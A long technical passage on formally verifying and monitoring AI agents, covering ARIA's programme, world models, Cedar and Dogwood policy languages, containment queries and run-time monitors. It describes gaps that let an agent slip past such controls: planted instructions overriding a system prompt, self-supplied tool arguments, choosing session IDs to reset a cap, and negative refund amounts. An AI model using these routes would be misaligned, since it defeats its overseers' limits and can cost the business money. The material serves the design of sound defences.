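Then ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed machine learning for this workflow. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities anyway. The £18 million for that part went into tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

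ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical-world applications, though existing projects continue to their scheduled end. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says the plan assumed that dangerous models might not become openly available, and that AI progress has proved this assumption wrong. Eight new cybersecurity projects share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

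These reasons do not include a failure of world models. Theory projects on them continue, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists as active one project on certifying AI agents in the world and another on supermartingale certificates. But the programme will now produce much less evidence about whether the full proposal works outside software. ARIA's cybersecurity call (2026) concerns proofs that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. In software, engineers can often describe the relevant part of the world exactly.

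### Can anyone write the world model?

Biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. Defenders of the proposal reply that physics does have one. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have precise models of fluids, structures and circuits, and some scientists are writing their models in Lean.

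People rarely derive the useful models from the fundamental laws, which is a problem for this reply. A physicist who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen ice, could not predict how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre and for friction, and many of these are based on measurements.

A world model doesn't need complete rules where a crude bound is good enough. For the warehouse robot, engineers don't have to derive the friction of rubber on concrete from particle physics, because they can measure the robot's braking on the worst patch of floor and add a safety margin.

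Sometimes there is no useful crude bound. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed in another paper that DNA synthesis machines be required to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Over-approximation doesn't help, because a model that treats every unstudied sequence as potentially dangerous would block nearly all new DNA, including new medicines. A synthesiser could prove the much narrower claim that an order contains no sequence from a list of known pathogens, which would still be useful.

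Software raises the same problem. An agent might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server. To rule this out, the world model would have to include that server's code and the code of every other machine the agent might reach. The robot's engineers could rely on a limit to how fast people move, but there is no comparable limit on what a customer may do after reading an email.

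Even with perfect rules, a prediction has to start from the current state of the world, which nobody can measure exactly. A verifier can handle this by proving the property for every state compatible with the measurements, as the robot's proof does with its margin of 0.1 metres. How long this works depends on how quickly small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, an uncertainty of 1% exceeds 100% after a week, and the set of possible states is then too large to prove much about. Measuring again each day with the same accuracy keeps the uncertainty at or below 2%.

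The robot is an easy case because it takes measurements ten times a second and can always fall back on standing still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that has its own proof. Releasing an engineered organism allows no fallback, and the proof would have to cover years based on a single set of measurements.

### Does the proof fit the object?

A proof about a design does not show that the machine in the warehouse matches the design. The brakes may wear, a supplier may change the tyres, or someone may leave a shelf in front of the sensor. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Junior, 2026) gives a small industrial example. Cheap controller boards run machinery, and existing tools verify their programs as if numbers could grow without limit, but many of the boards store numbers in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767.

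This is the same mismatch as in the search routine with 32-bit numbers, but here it affects physical equipment. If a board reads a tank's level as a number from 0 to 1,023 and multiplies it by 40 in signed 16-bit arithmetic, a reading of 820 becomes −32,736, and the full-tank alarm never sounds.

The model needed each board's real input range as well as the 16-bit limit. Junior first checked 123 real programs for overflow while letting the sensors return any value. The check raised false alarms on 54 of them and found no genuine defects. If a program multiplies the reading by 30 instead of 40, the largest real product is 30,690, which fits. But a solver that can choose any reading will still report an overflow at 1,100, which the sensor can't produce. Once Junior added a description of each board's real input range, all 54 false alarms disappeared. Over-approximation therefore has to stay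 fairly close to the hardware, or engineers will learn to ignore the tool.

Defenders answer the mismatch objection by designing objects, including hardware, so that people can verify them. Some evidence for this comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann recalls that its verified software components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. This is good evidence about software on real machines, but weaker evidence about brakes and tyres, which change after the proof is finished and need inspections.

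Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. If the robot brakes more slowly than the model allows, the monitor can report it and take the robot out of service. This helps when the mismatch shows up before anyone gets hurt, but a person who steps out from behind a shelf breaks the assumption about the sensor and may be hit before the monitor can respond.

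Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because one then has to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He seems to be right about AI systems with open-ended effects, because listing the assumptions would be as hard as the original problem. For the robot, moving the problem helps, because it replaces the question "Is this neural network safe around people?" with questions about brakes, walking speeds and a sensor, which a safety inspector knows how to test. The proof also shows exactly which assumptions need testing, though threat modelling is still the way to find problems like the shelf.

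### What would it cost?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit, verified programs written by AI can compete with general AI systems, which some people propose they replace. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming such programs at the tasks that suit it best. He also thinks that restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last long, since anyone can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and carry it out.

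This objection is strong against replacing neural networks but weaker against supervising them. The robot keeps its network, and the verified part only decides when to brake. The company loses speed because the robot stops at 6.5 metres when 2.7 would usually be enough. Better brakes and sensors would narrow this gap. Whether a competitor without the check would win the business depends on how much customers, insurers and regulators care about accidents.

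Proofs already take less work to write, as the AI-written compression library lean-zip shows. Ammann expects the work to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. But writing proofs faster doesn't reveal how a drug behaves in the body.

A proof that one company's AI respects its limits doesn't stop someone else from downloading an open model and running it without a gatekeeper. Defenders of the proposal have mostly answered by hardening software, cryptographic systems and hardware to withstand attacks by any AI. ARIA's move to cybersecurity follows the same reasoning. Proofs about these systems don't cover an AI that persuades a person or builds something outside them.

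### Rice's theorem

Some people think Rice's theorem rules out proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever pays an unapproved refund of more than $500. Take any program P that has no access to the payment tool, and write a program Q that runs P and, if P finishes, refunds $900 without approval. Q breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. So the checker could tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

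The theorem is about checkers that must handle every program, but a company can choose which programs it runs. If it guards the payment tool with a few lines of code that refuse unapproved refunds above $500, the rule holds even when the system contains Q, whether or not P ever finishes. The proof is about those few lines, so it doesn't require predicting what Q will do.

A sound checker can also be incomplete and reject some safe programs, just as the robot stops for people who are in no danger. Even a checker that rejects every program is sound. If an AI agent writes new programs, the company can require a proof with each one and run only those whose proofs a small checker accepts. The company then has to do without the safe programs that have no such proof, and how much that matters depends on the job.

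The theorem rules out a universal screening tool that would let through all harmless code and stop all harmful code. It doesn't rule out verifying a fixed neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps, because that computation is finite. The obstacle in that case is the amount of computation required, as with the 2³⁰⁰ cases of a small network.

### Mishaps and forbidden calls

An AI system can be required both to make no forbidden tool calls and to cause no accidents. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot through tool calls that set its speed. Proving that no call for more than 2 metres per second gets through requires only a model of the calls. To prove that the robot never hits anyone, engineers also need to model the brakes, the sensor and the people in the warehouse.

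The difference is much larger for the refund agent. Proving that it never issues an unapproved refund requires modeling only the refund call and its approval. Proving that it never causes the company a serious loss would require a model of fraudsters, customers' reactions, the bank and perhaps the press. Nobody has such a model, and using one that allowed for enough possible outcomes to be safe would mean forbidding most refunds.

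Permissions are small enough for today's solvers to handle. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how a group at Nvidia encodes the permissions of long-running agents as formulas for z3, so that each question about a change to them is another formula. A proof about these permissions covers what the agent may do, but not the consequences of permitted actions, and it assumes that the recorded actions match their real effects.

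## Declarative policies and what can be proved about them

A retailer could put the rule that refunds above $500 need approval in several places. The easiest is the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each conversation. Models mostly follow the system prompt, but instructions planted in a customer's email can override it. Anthropic and OpenAI also guide training with long documents in ordinary English that describe how their models should behave. These documents can help a model in situations no rule covers, but they don't guarantee the outcome of any particular refund request. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that planted instructions or the model's own errors can defeat both prompts and training. It therefore wants the rules enforced outside the model.

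A programmer could instead write the limit into the code of the refund tool. No email can change that code, but a company with many tools ends up with rules scattered across all of them. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do list application in which four nested conditions decide whether a user may see a list. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and mistakes of this kind account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. To find out whether a list's editors can do everything its readers can, an auditor has to read the program. Changing a rule also means changing the program, often in several places.

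A declarative policy is a set of rules that define which actions are allowed or forbidden, but not how to carry out the check. The policy is separate from the agent and the application. Before each action, the application requests a decision from a policy engine. A retailer can then change its refund limit without touching the refund tool, and an auditor can read the rules in one place. The rules also have an exact meaning, so a solver can answer questions about them.

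### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what in an application. A request to its engine has four parts. The principal is whoever wants to act. When an agent is acting, the principal can be the person whose login it uses. The action is the operation, such as a refund, and the resource is what it affects, such as an order. The context is a record of other facts about the request, such as the amount.

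A Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope then says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions. With amounts in whole dollars, the refund rule is:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 || context.approved };
```

The symbol `||` means "or". The scope doesn't restrict the principal or the resource, so the rule applies to every user and every order.

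The rule depends on where the value of `approved` comes from. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, policies in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, read a tool call's arguments through the context and read facts from the user's login through tags. The agent writes the arguments, so if `approved` were one of them, the agent could approve its own refunds. The retailer's approval system therefore has to supply it. One of AWS's example policies has a similar weakness. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but reads that date from the tool call, so an agent can get past the rule by supplying a later order date, unless the refund tool checks the date again.

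The engine evaluates each policy and combines the results:

*Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy is true of it and no forbid policy is.*

Cedar denies requests by default, so with no policies at all it denies everything. A forbid policy overrides every permit policy, including ones added later. A security team can therefore forbid refunds to accounts under investigation without reading the permit policies.

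The order of the policies makes no difference, since evaluating one policy can't change the data that another reads. The engine can also skip policies whose scope doesn't match the request. In experiments by Cutler and colleagues, skipping them made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

Evaluating a policy can also produce an error, for example when the policy reads a field that the context doesn't contain. Cedar then skips that policy and decides from the others. According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying a request whenever any policy produced an error. They rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 policies might start denying every request if the 101st contained a mistake.

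Skipping a permit policy can only take permissions away, but skipping a forbid policy can grant them. Suppose the retailer had written its limit like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.approved };
```

When no errors occur, these two policies allow the same refunds as the single permit policy. If a fault in the approval system leaves `approved` out of the context and the agent requests a $900 refund, the forbid policy ends in an error, Cedar skips it, and the permit policy allows the refund. With the single permit policy, the same fault leaves no policy that permits the refund, so Cedar denies it.

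Cedar's validator catches many such errors in advance. It checks policies against a schema, which lists the fields each kind of request contains. If the schema marks `approved` as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. Some errors remain possible, such as reading an attribute of a user who is missing from the data the application supplied.

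Sankar and colleagues' engine denies the call when an error occurs. This is probably the better choice for refunds, because a customer can wait while someone fixes a policy, but money paid to a fraudster may be unrecoverable. An application that uses Cedar can also deny the call on an error, because Cedar's engine reports every error along with its decision.

### Asking what a change allows

Suppose the retailer decides to exempt managers from the $500 limit and adds a policy:

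```
permit (
  principal in Group::"managers",
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource
);
```

Let allow_old(*r*) mean that the old policies allow the request *r*, and let allow_new(*r*) mean the same for the new ones. To find out whether the change grants anything extra, one asks an SMT solver whether any *r* satisfies

allow_new(*r*) ∧ ¬allow_old(*r*),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This is called a containment query. If no request satisfies the formula, the requests that the new policies allow are all contained in the set that the old ones allowed.

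A compiler produces the formula from the policies. It replaces the amount with a variable for a 64-bit integer, the approval with a true-or-false variable, and the test for managers with a test of whether a set contains the managers' group. The engine also uses 64-bit integers, so arithmetic gives the same results in the formula and the running program. The formula represents errors too, because a policy that ends in an error has a different effect from one that evaluates to false.

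For refund requests, with ∨ for "or", the two sets of policies become:

allow_old(*r*) = (amount ≤ 500) ∨ approved

allow_new(*r*) = (amount ≤ 500) ∨ approved ∨ manager

The query then simplifies to

manager ∧ (amount > 500) ∧ ¬approved.

This has solutions, and the solver returns one of them as a counterexample: a manager refunding $501 without approval.

The retailer wanted managers to have this permission, so the counterexample isn't a mistake. The next check is whether anyone else gained permissions. Adding ¬manager to the query makes it contradictory, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that only managers did.

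A single counterexample can also make a change look smaller than it is. The solver may return a manager refunding $501, even though a refund of $1,000,000 satisfies the same formula. If the retailer adds to the formula a condition that the amount exceeds $5,000, the solver will still find a solution, and the retailer may realise that it forgot to set an upper limit.

The new policy would have had no effect if the retailer had written its limit as a forbid policy, because a forbid policy overrides every permit. The containment query would return "unsatisfiable", and managers would still need approval for a $501 refund. To exempt them, the retailer would have to change the `unless` clause of the forbid policy.

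Swapping the old and new policies in the query finds permissions that a change takes away. Cutler and colleagues give an example from their to-do list application. One policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Someone merges the two into a single permit policy but mistakenly excludes interns from both actions. The solver returns a request from an intern, Aaron, to see his own lists, which only the old policies allowed. If neither direction of the query has a solution, the two sets of policies are equivalent. On the example applications, building and solving such a formula took 75 milliseconds on average.

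### Why the language has no loops

Because of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer these queries for all ordinary programs. Cedar's designers avoided the problem by leaving out recursion and general loops, so evaluating a Cedar policy always ends, and the compiler can translate the policy into a formula one operator at a time. A loop over the items in an order would need a copy of its body in the formula for each item, and an order can contain any number of items. A Cedar policy therefore can't add up the items in an order, and the application has to calculate the total and supply it.

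Nested groups could reintroduce recursion. A clerk may belong to a team, which belongs to a department, which belongs to a region, and Cedar's `in` operator checks all the levels. Cedar avoids the recursion by treating the complete set of groups above each user or group as data. But the solver can generate arbitrary data, and it might generate a case in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Any counterexample that relied on this circular membership would be a false alarm.

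Cutler and colleagues add the condition that no group belongs to itself, but only for the finitely many users and groups that the policies refer to. Imposing it on every possible group would require formulas with "for every", which make the problem undecidable, so the solver might run out of time or return "unknown". They proved that the limited condition is enough to make their translation sound and complete, which means that the solver reports a difference between two sets of policies exactly when some valid request exposes one. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorization language had a translation that was sound, complete and decidable.

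Rego, one of those earlier languages, is popular and more expressive. It derives from Datalog, a database query language, and its rules can search nested data and compute new values as well as return a yes or no. This makes Rego useful for many jobs besides authorization, but a general analyser has to handle more features. Rego is also slower, at least on the three example applications that Cutler and colleagues tested, where Cedar's engine was between 43 and 81 times as fast. Cedar's designers chose the examples, so the figures may overstate its advantage. Speed matters if an agent has to wait for a decision before every tool call.

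Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is closer to a component of a policy language. A CEL expression computes a value, often true or false, and the surrounding system determines what happens next. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers, uses CEL in rules about which changes to accept. CEL also has a policy format that returns the result of the first condition that holds, so the order of its rules matters. CEL expressions can test whether any item in a list meets a condition. The test always finishes on an actual list, but a solver trying to prove something about the expression has to account for lists of every length.

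### Policy analysis in use

In AgentCore, a gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policy doesn't permit. It also leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the policy would always deny. AWS runs its Cedar analysis when the company writes a policy or has a language model draft one, and again when the company attaches it. If the analysis finds a likely mistake, the attachment fails and the company gets a description of the problem.

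Several of these checks need no query from the company. One of AWS's examples permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". The solver proves that this policy can never allow anything. Another example permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which is every order. The analysis also finds conflicts between policies. In one pair, a permit policy allows refunds below $100 for gold customers, but a forbid policy blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permit policy never takes effect. The solver can't determine which policy is wrong. Whoever wrote the forbid policy may have meant to block refunds above $500.

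AWS also compares old and new policies, and reports for each action whether the new set is equivalent or more permissive. In one example, a policy permits discounts on orders of 50 or more units unless they include limited-edition products. An edit then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 units. The new policy is more permissive even though it has an extra condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

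The automatic checks look for patterns that are nearly always mistakes. A policy that permits refunds up to $5,000 when the company meant $500 has none of these patterns, so it passes. The gateway also can't control calls that don't go through it. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, a separate AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules.

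Nvidia applies containment queries to agents' permissions. Its OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests. For example, it can let an agent read from an online service but block changes through the same interface. An agent that works for days may need permissions that nobody foresaw, and someone has to review every proposed change to them.

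The policy prover that Watson described in September 2026 is meant to help check that an agent's permissions never cross a boundary set by the operator. It runs a containment query with this boundary in place of the old policy. Nvidia's *OpenShell* explains that the query either proves the permissions stay inside the boundary or returns a concrete action that falls outside it. The query includes access that comes from connected services, which a reviewer could miss when reading only the proposed change.

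A change can stay inside the boundary and still be far too broad. If an agent needs to read one file and the proposal opens a whole repository, the boundary check passes as long as the operator allowed access to that repository. A second query that compares the proposal with the agent's current permissions would find the extra access. Both queries cover only the permissions that the prover's model includes. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar for its sandbox policies, and *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one of the reasons.

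Google released a verification framework for CEL in August 2026. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it as a way to check policies that AI agents write, since an agent may produce a policy that passes all the existing tests but fails on other inputs. The framework can use the z3 solver to check whether two expressions are equivalent. In one example, a rule accepts traffic if it is "production and port 80, or production and port 443". An agent shortens this to "production and port 80, or port 443". Without parentheses, the production condition applies only to port 80, so the solver returns a counterexample with port 443 outside production.

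The framework can also check whether an expression is true for every input. For example, a rule that assumes every port number is either at most 80 or above 1,024 fails on port 81. For larger policies, a policy's author can state assumptions and a conclusion that must follow from them. In Google's example, an unapproved request from someone who isn't an administrator must never succeed. The solver finds that the policy's first condition admits privileged software into production without checking for approval or administrator status.

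CEL lets developers add their own functions, but the solver has no information about what they compute. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the framework reports "Inconclusive" instead of a violation. This prevents false alarms, but it leaves the question unresolved for the custom logic that a company may be least sure about. The framework also limits how deeply it analyses nested data, such as lists of lists. Developers can raise the limit, but checks then take longer. Because the checking is bounded, finding no violation doesn't rule out one in data nested beyond the limit.

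### One request at a time

A containment query covers all possible requests, but it checks each one separately. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the policy still allows a $900 refund split into two of $450. The solver can't report this as a violation because the formula has variables for only one request.

The retailer can partly enforce a daily refund limit by having the application put the total of the day's earlier refunds into the context. The policy can then require that this total plus the new amount stay below the limit, and the solver can analyse that rule like any other. But the guarantee now depends on the application keeping the total correctly. If two refunds arrive at the same moment, the application may report a total of zero for both, and Cedar will allow both. A rule such as "look up the customer's order before refunding it" needs even more bookkeeping. One reason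 Raman gives for OpenShell's move to Cedar is a path to temporal policies, which are rules about how actions follow one another over time.

The other limit comes from the query. A containment proof compares the new policies with the old ones, so if the old ones were too generous, equally generous new ones will pass. A check against an operator's boundary has the same weakness if the boundary is too wide. For the managers' exemption, the solver can prove that only managers gain a permission. The proof doesn't cover how often managers commit refund fraud or how many of them share a password, both of which the retailer needs to know before deciding whether the exemption is a good idea.

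## Rules about sequences of actions

Suppose the retailer adds a daily cap of $500 on what the agent may pay out without a manager's approval. Two $400 refunds on the same day are each within the $500 limit for a single refund, but together they exceed the daily cap. The retailer can enforce the cap with a run-time monitor, a program that records the agent's actions and checks the record before allowing the next one, instead of having the application keep a running total for Cedar.

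### What a monitor can enforce

A rule about sequences sorts all possible traces into those that follow it and those that break it. The rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The daily cap is a safety property, because once the agent has paid out $800 on Monday, no later event changes that.

"Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite log can prove a violation, because a customer who has waited a month may still get an answer tomorrow. Formally, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "each accepted claim gets exactly one refund"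 combines the safety property "never more than one" with the liveness property "eventually at least one".

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run, has no knowledge of the program, and can only stop the run. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no run following the rule shares. When the monitor stops a run that breaks the rule, it has seen only finitely many events, and it would stop any other run that began with the same events. Since it must not stop a run that follows the rule, every run with that beginning must break the rule.

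Not every safety property can be enforced by stopping the agent. "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property because a violation can be detected once the 24 hours are up, but stopping the agent then doesn't produce an answer. The monitor also needs to observe every relevant event and act before the event takes effect.

Unlike Schneider's monitor, which can only stop the agent, AgentCore's gateway can refuse one call and let the agent carry on. In *Edit Automata*, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) studied monitors that can suppress actions and insert new ones, and showed that they can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. One example is the rule that an entry in the company's accounts eventually follows every refund. If a monitor that can only stop the agent lets a refund through, the agent may never write the entry. A monitor that can suppress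 and insert actions can hold the refund back until the agent submits the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself. But it can't hold back a lookup if the agent needs the result for its next step, and it can't insert a sensible reply to an angry customer unless it has another language model to write one.

Some requirements can't be judged from a single run at all. Suppose the agent reads confidential customer records and also emails a delivery firm. The retailer wants the emails to reveal nothing about the records. One way to define this is non-interference: in any two runs that differ only in the confidential data, the delivery firm receives the same emails. If the agent writes "use the side entrance" for customers with a large unpaid debt and "use the front entrance" for everyone else, each email looks harmless. The leak appears only when someone compares two runs. (For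 a language model, the two runs also have to use the same random numbers, or the emails may differ by chance.)

Michael Clarkson and Schneider (2010) named such requirements hyperproperties. Unlike a property, which each trace satisfies or violates on its own, a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Another example is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be below one second.

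A monitor that watches one run can't enforce non-interference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter safety property, such as "after reading a customer record, the agent sends no email outside the company". The delivery firm then gets only emails that the agent wrote before it had any confidential data. However, a customer-service agent reads a record in almost every conversation, so this rule would block most of its useful emails. Tracking individual pieces of data with labels would block fewer of them.

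### Writing the rules in Dogwood

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules about an agent's earlier actions. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and permit and forbid policies combine as they do in Cedar. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates this clause against the recorded history and puts the result into Cedar's context, and Cedar then decides as usual.

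AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of events in the history. The engine records a *request* when it authorises a call, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can match events by their arguments and, for responses, by the tool's output.

Dogwood's operators look backwards from the current request:

- `formerly within 1h A` is true if an event matching A happened in the last hour.
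- `A since within 1h B` is true if an event matching B happened in the last hour and A has been true at every event after it.
- `count` gives the number of matching events in a time window, and `sum` adds up one of their fields.

With AWS's long names shortened, the retailer's cap looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
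    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
        (Action::"Refund"::request{
           eventResource: resource,
           input.amount: a } && tp(t)))) == paid
    && paid <= 500
};
```

The sum includes the current request. The first $400 refund brings the sum to $400, so the engine allows it. The second would bring the sum to $800, so the engine denies that refund and records an error. A denied request doesn't count towards the sum, so the agent can still refund $100. The variable `t` stands for the moment of each event. Without it, two $400 refunds would match the same value of `a` and count once. In AgentCore the resource is the gateway, so the sum covers refunds for all orders. If the resource were the order, the same rule would set a separate cap for each order.

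The rule adds up requests rather than responses, which stops an agent from exceeding the cap by sending several requests at once. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. No transfer has finished when the engine makes its decisions, so a rule that adds up responses gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. A rule that adds up requests denies the third. It errs on the side of caution, because a refund that the engine authorised still counts towards the cap if the payment tool fails to make it.

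The 24 hours are a rolling window, and Dogwood doesn't yet have windows tied to the calendar. This is mostly an advantage for a daily cap, because the agent can't pay $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. But AgentCore doesn't accept windows longer than 24 hours, so the retailer can't write a weekly cap in the same way.

Larger refunds need approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a similar rule for selling shares, which uses `formerly within 1h` to require an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares. Under that rule, the agent could sell the shares again within the hour on the same approval. For refunds, `since` makes each approval good for one use:

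```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"Refund"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.order: context.input.order }
  since within 1h
  Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.order: context.input.order,
     input.amount: context.input.amount,
     output.approved: true }
};
```

This rule permits a refund if a manager approved the same amount for the same order in the last hour and the agent hasn't completed a refund for that order since that approval. If the customer asks for $600, gets approval and then changes the amount to $6,000, no approval matches.

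The rule still allows a duplicate refund if the agent sends the approved refund twice at the same moment, because neither request has produced a response yet. Replacing `response` with `request` in the first condition would make every refund block itself, since the history includes the current request. The retailer can instead add a forbid policy that uses `count` to reject more than one refund request per order within an hour. The agent then has to wait an hour to retry if the payment tool fails.

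A policy might require two managers to approve very large refunds. AWS warns that `count` counts events, so one manager approving twice would satisfy a rule that asks for two approvals. InfoQ lists a Dogwood operator that counts distinct values, which would fit this policy better.

All these rules depend only on the past, so they are safety properties. InfoQ reports that liveness properties are on AWS's roadmap for Dogwood. By Schneider's argument, an engine that only allows or denies calls can't enforce liveness properties, so AWS will need to add another mechanism, such as deadlines that trigger an action.

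### What the history leaves out

A rule about past actions works only if the record of those actions is reliable. According to InfoQ's summary, Dogwood's repository requires trusted timestamps and authenticated events, so nobody can backdate a refund or insert a fake approval. Field names must also stay the same, storage must survive crashes, and one customer's history must never mix with another's. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for exploring the language and advises against using it to authorise real actions, so a company that doesn't use AgentCore has to build much of this infrastructure itself.

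In AgentCore's version, the engine considers only events from the current session, and the caller chooses the session ID. If the retailer's software opens a new session for each customer conversation, which would be a natural design, the "daily cap" allows $500 per conversation, so ten conversations could cost $5,000. AWS says its rate limits don't stop a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session.

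Amazon is more confident in its announcement, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* reproduces. It tells security leaders that the boundary holds throughout the agent's actions, and that the agent can't reason around a policy it doesn't see. But if the agent's code picks the session ID, the agent can get around the cap without seeing the policy. To prevent this, the retailer has to let trusted software assign the ID and keep it the same for the whole day. A second cap in the payment system would be a sensible backup.

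Adding or updating a temporal policy also erases the history, because AgentCore ends the open sessions and the next session starts with an empty record. An agent that has paid out $500 by noon can then pay another $500.

If the history is lost, the engine denies large refunds until a manager approves them again, because the approval rule requires a past event. However, it allows refunds beyond the cap, because it no longer counts the earlier ones. It also allows outside emails that a rule should forbid after the agent has read a customer record. Where possible, it is safer to require a record of permission than to check for a record of wrongdoing.

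### Checking a run and proving a policy

A monitor checks one trace as it happens and makes sure it follows the policy, but the policy itself may not achieve what the retailer wants. To find out, one has to prove that no sequence of permitted actions breaks an invariant, a condition that should hold at every moment.

This example uses the cap again but ignores approvals and the 24-hour window. Let *s* be the sum that the policy computes and *m* the money the retailer has paid out, both starting at zero. The policy allows a refund of amount *a* if *s* + *a* ≤ 500, and *s* then becomes *s* + *a*. If the payment tool pays, *m* becomes *m* + *a*. If the tool fails, *m* stays the same. The invariant is *m* ≤ 500.

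It is false because Dogwood's `Long` type includes negative numbers, so the agent can request a refund of −$10,000. The engine authorises this because the sum is below 500, and *s* falls to −10,000. The payment tool rejects the negative amount, so *m* stays at zero. The agent then requests $10,400, which raises the sum to 400, so the engine allows the refund. The monitor has enforced the policy correctly at every step.

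The repair is to require *a* > 0. To prove that this is enough, one shows that the invariant holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it. But *m* ≤ 500 is too weak for this argument. A solver would object with *m* = 500, *s* = 0 and *a* = 100, a combination that can't occur but that the invariant doesn't exclude. The stronger invariant

*m* ≤ *s* and *s* ≤ 500

works. Both parts hold when *s* and *m* are zero. After a permitted refund, the money paid is at most *m* + *a*, which is at most *s* + *a*, which the policy keeps at or below 500. A solver can check this single step for all values of *s*, *m* and *a*, and the result covers sequences of any length. The proof does assume that the engine decides requests one at a time and records each before the next.

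Dogwood doesn't come with proofs like this. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar because Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions. Dogwood is based on metric first-order temporal logic, which expresses statements about data and time. Checking such a statement against a recorded history is a finite computation, though it may slow down as the history grows. Proving something about every possible history is much harder, because histories can have any length and contain any values, and no algorithm can settle all such questions.

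### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight, which checks rules about sequences in advance, as a preview on December 1, 2026. In a keynote reported in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), chief executive Matt Garman argued that small error rates add up over long tasks. In his example, an agent that gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (more precisely 37%, if the errors are independent). Greenlight can help with only some of these errors. Blocking a forbidden refund prevents the loss but doesn't solve the customer's problem, and a refund to the wrong customer may not break any rule.

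In Greenlight, a language model drafts rules from documents such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. According to Pogorelec, automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block.
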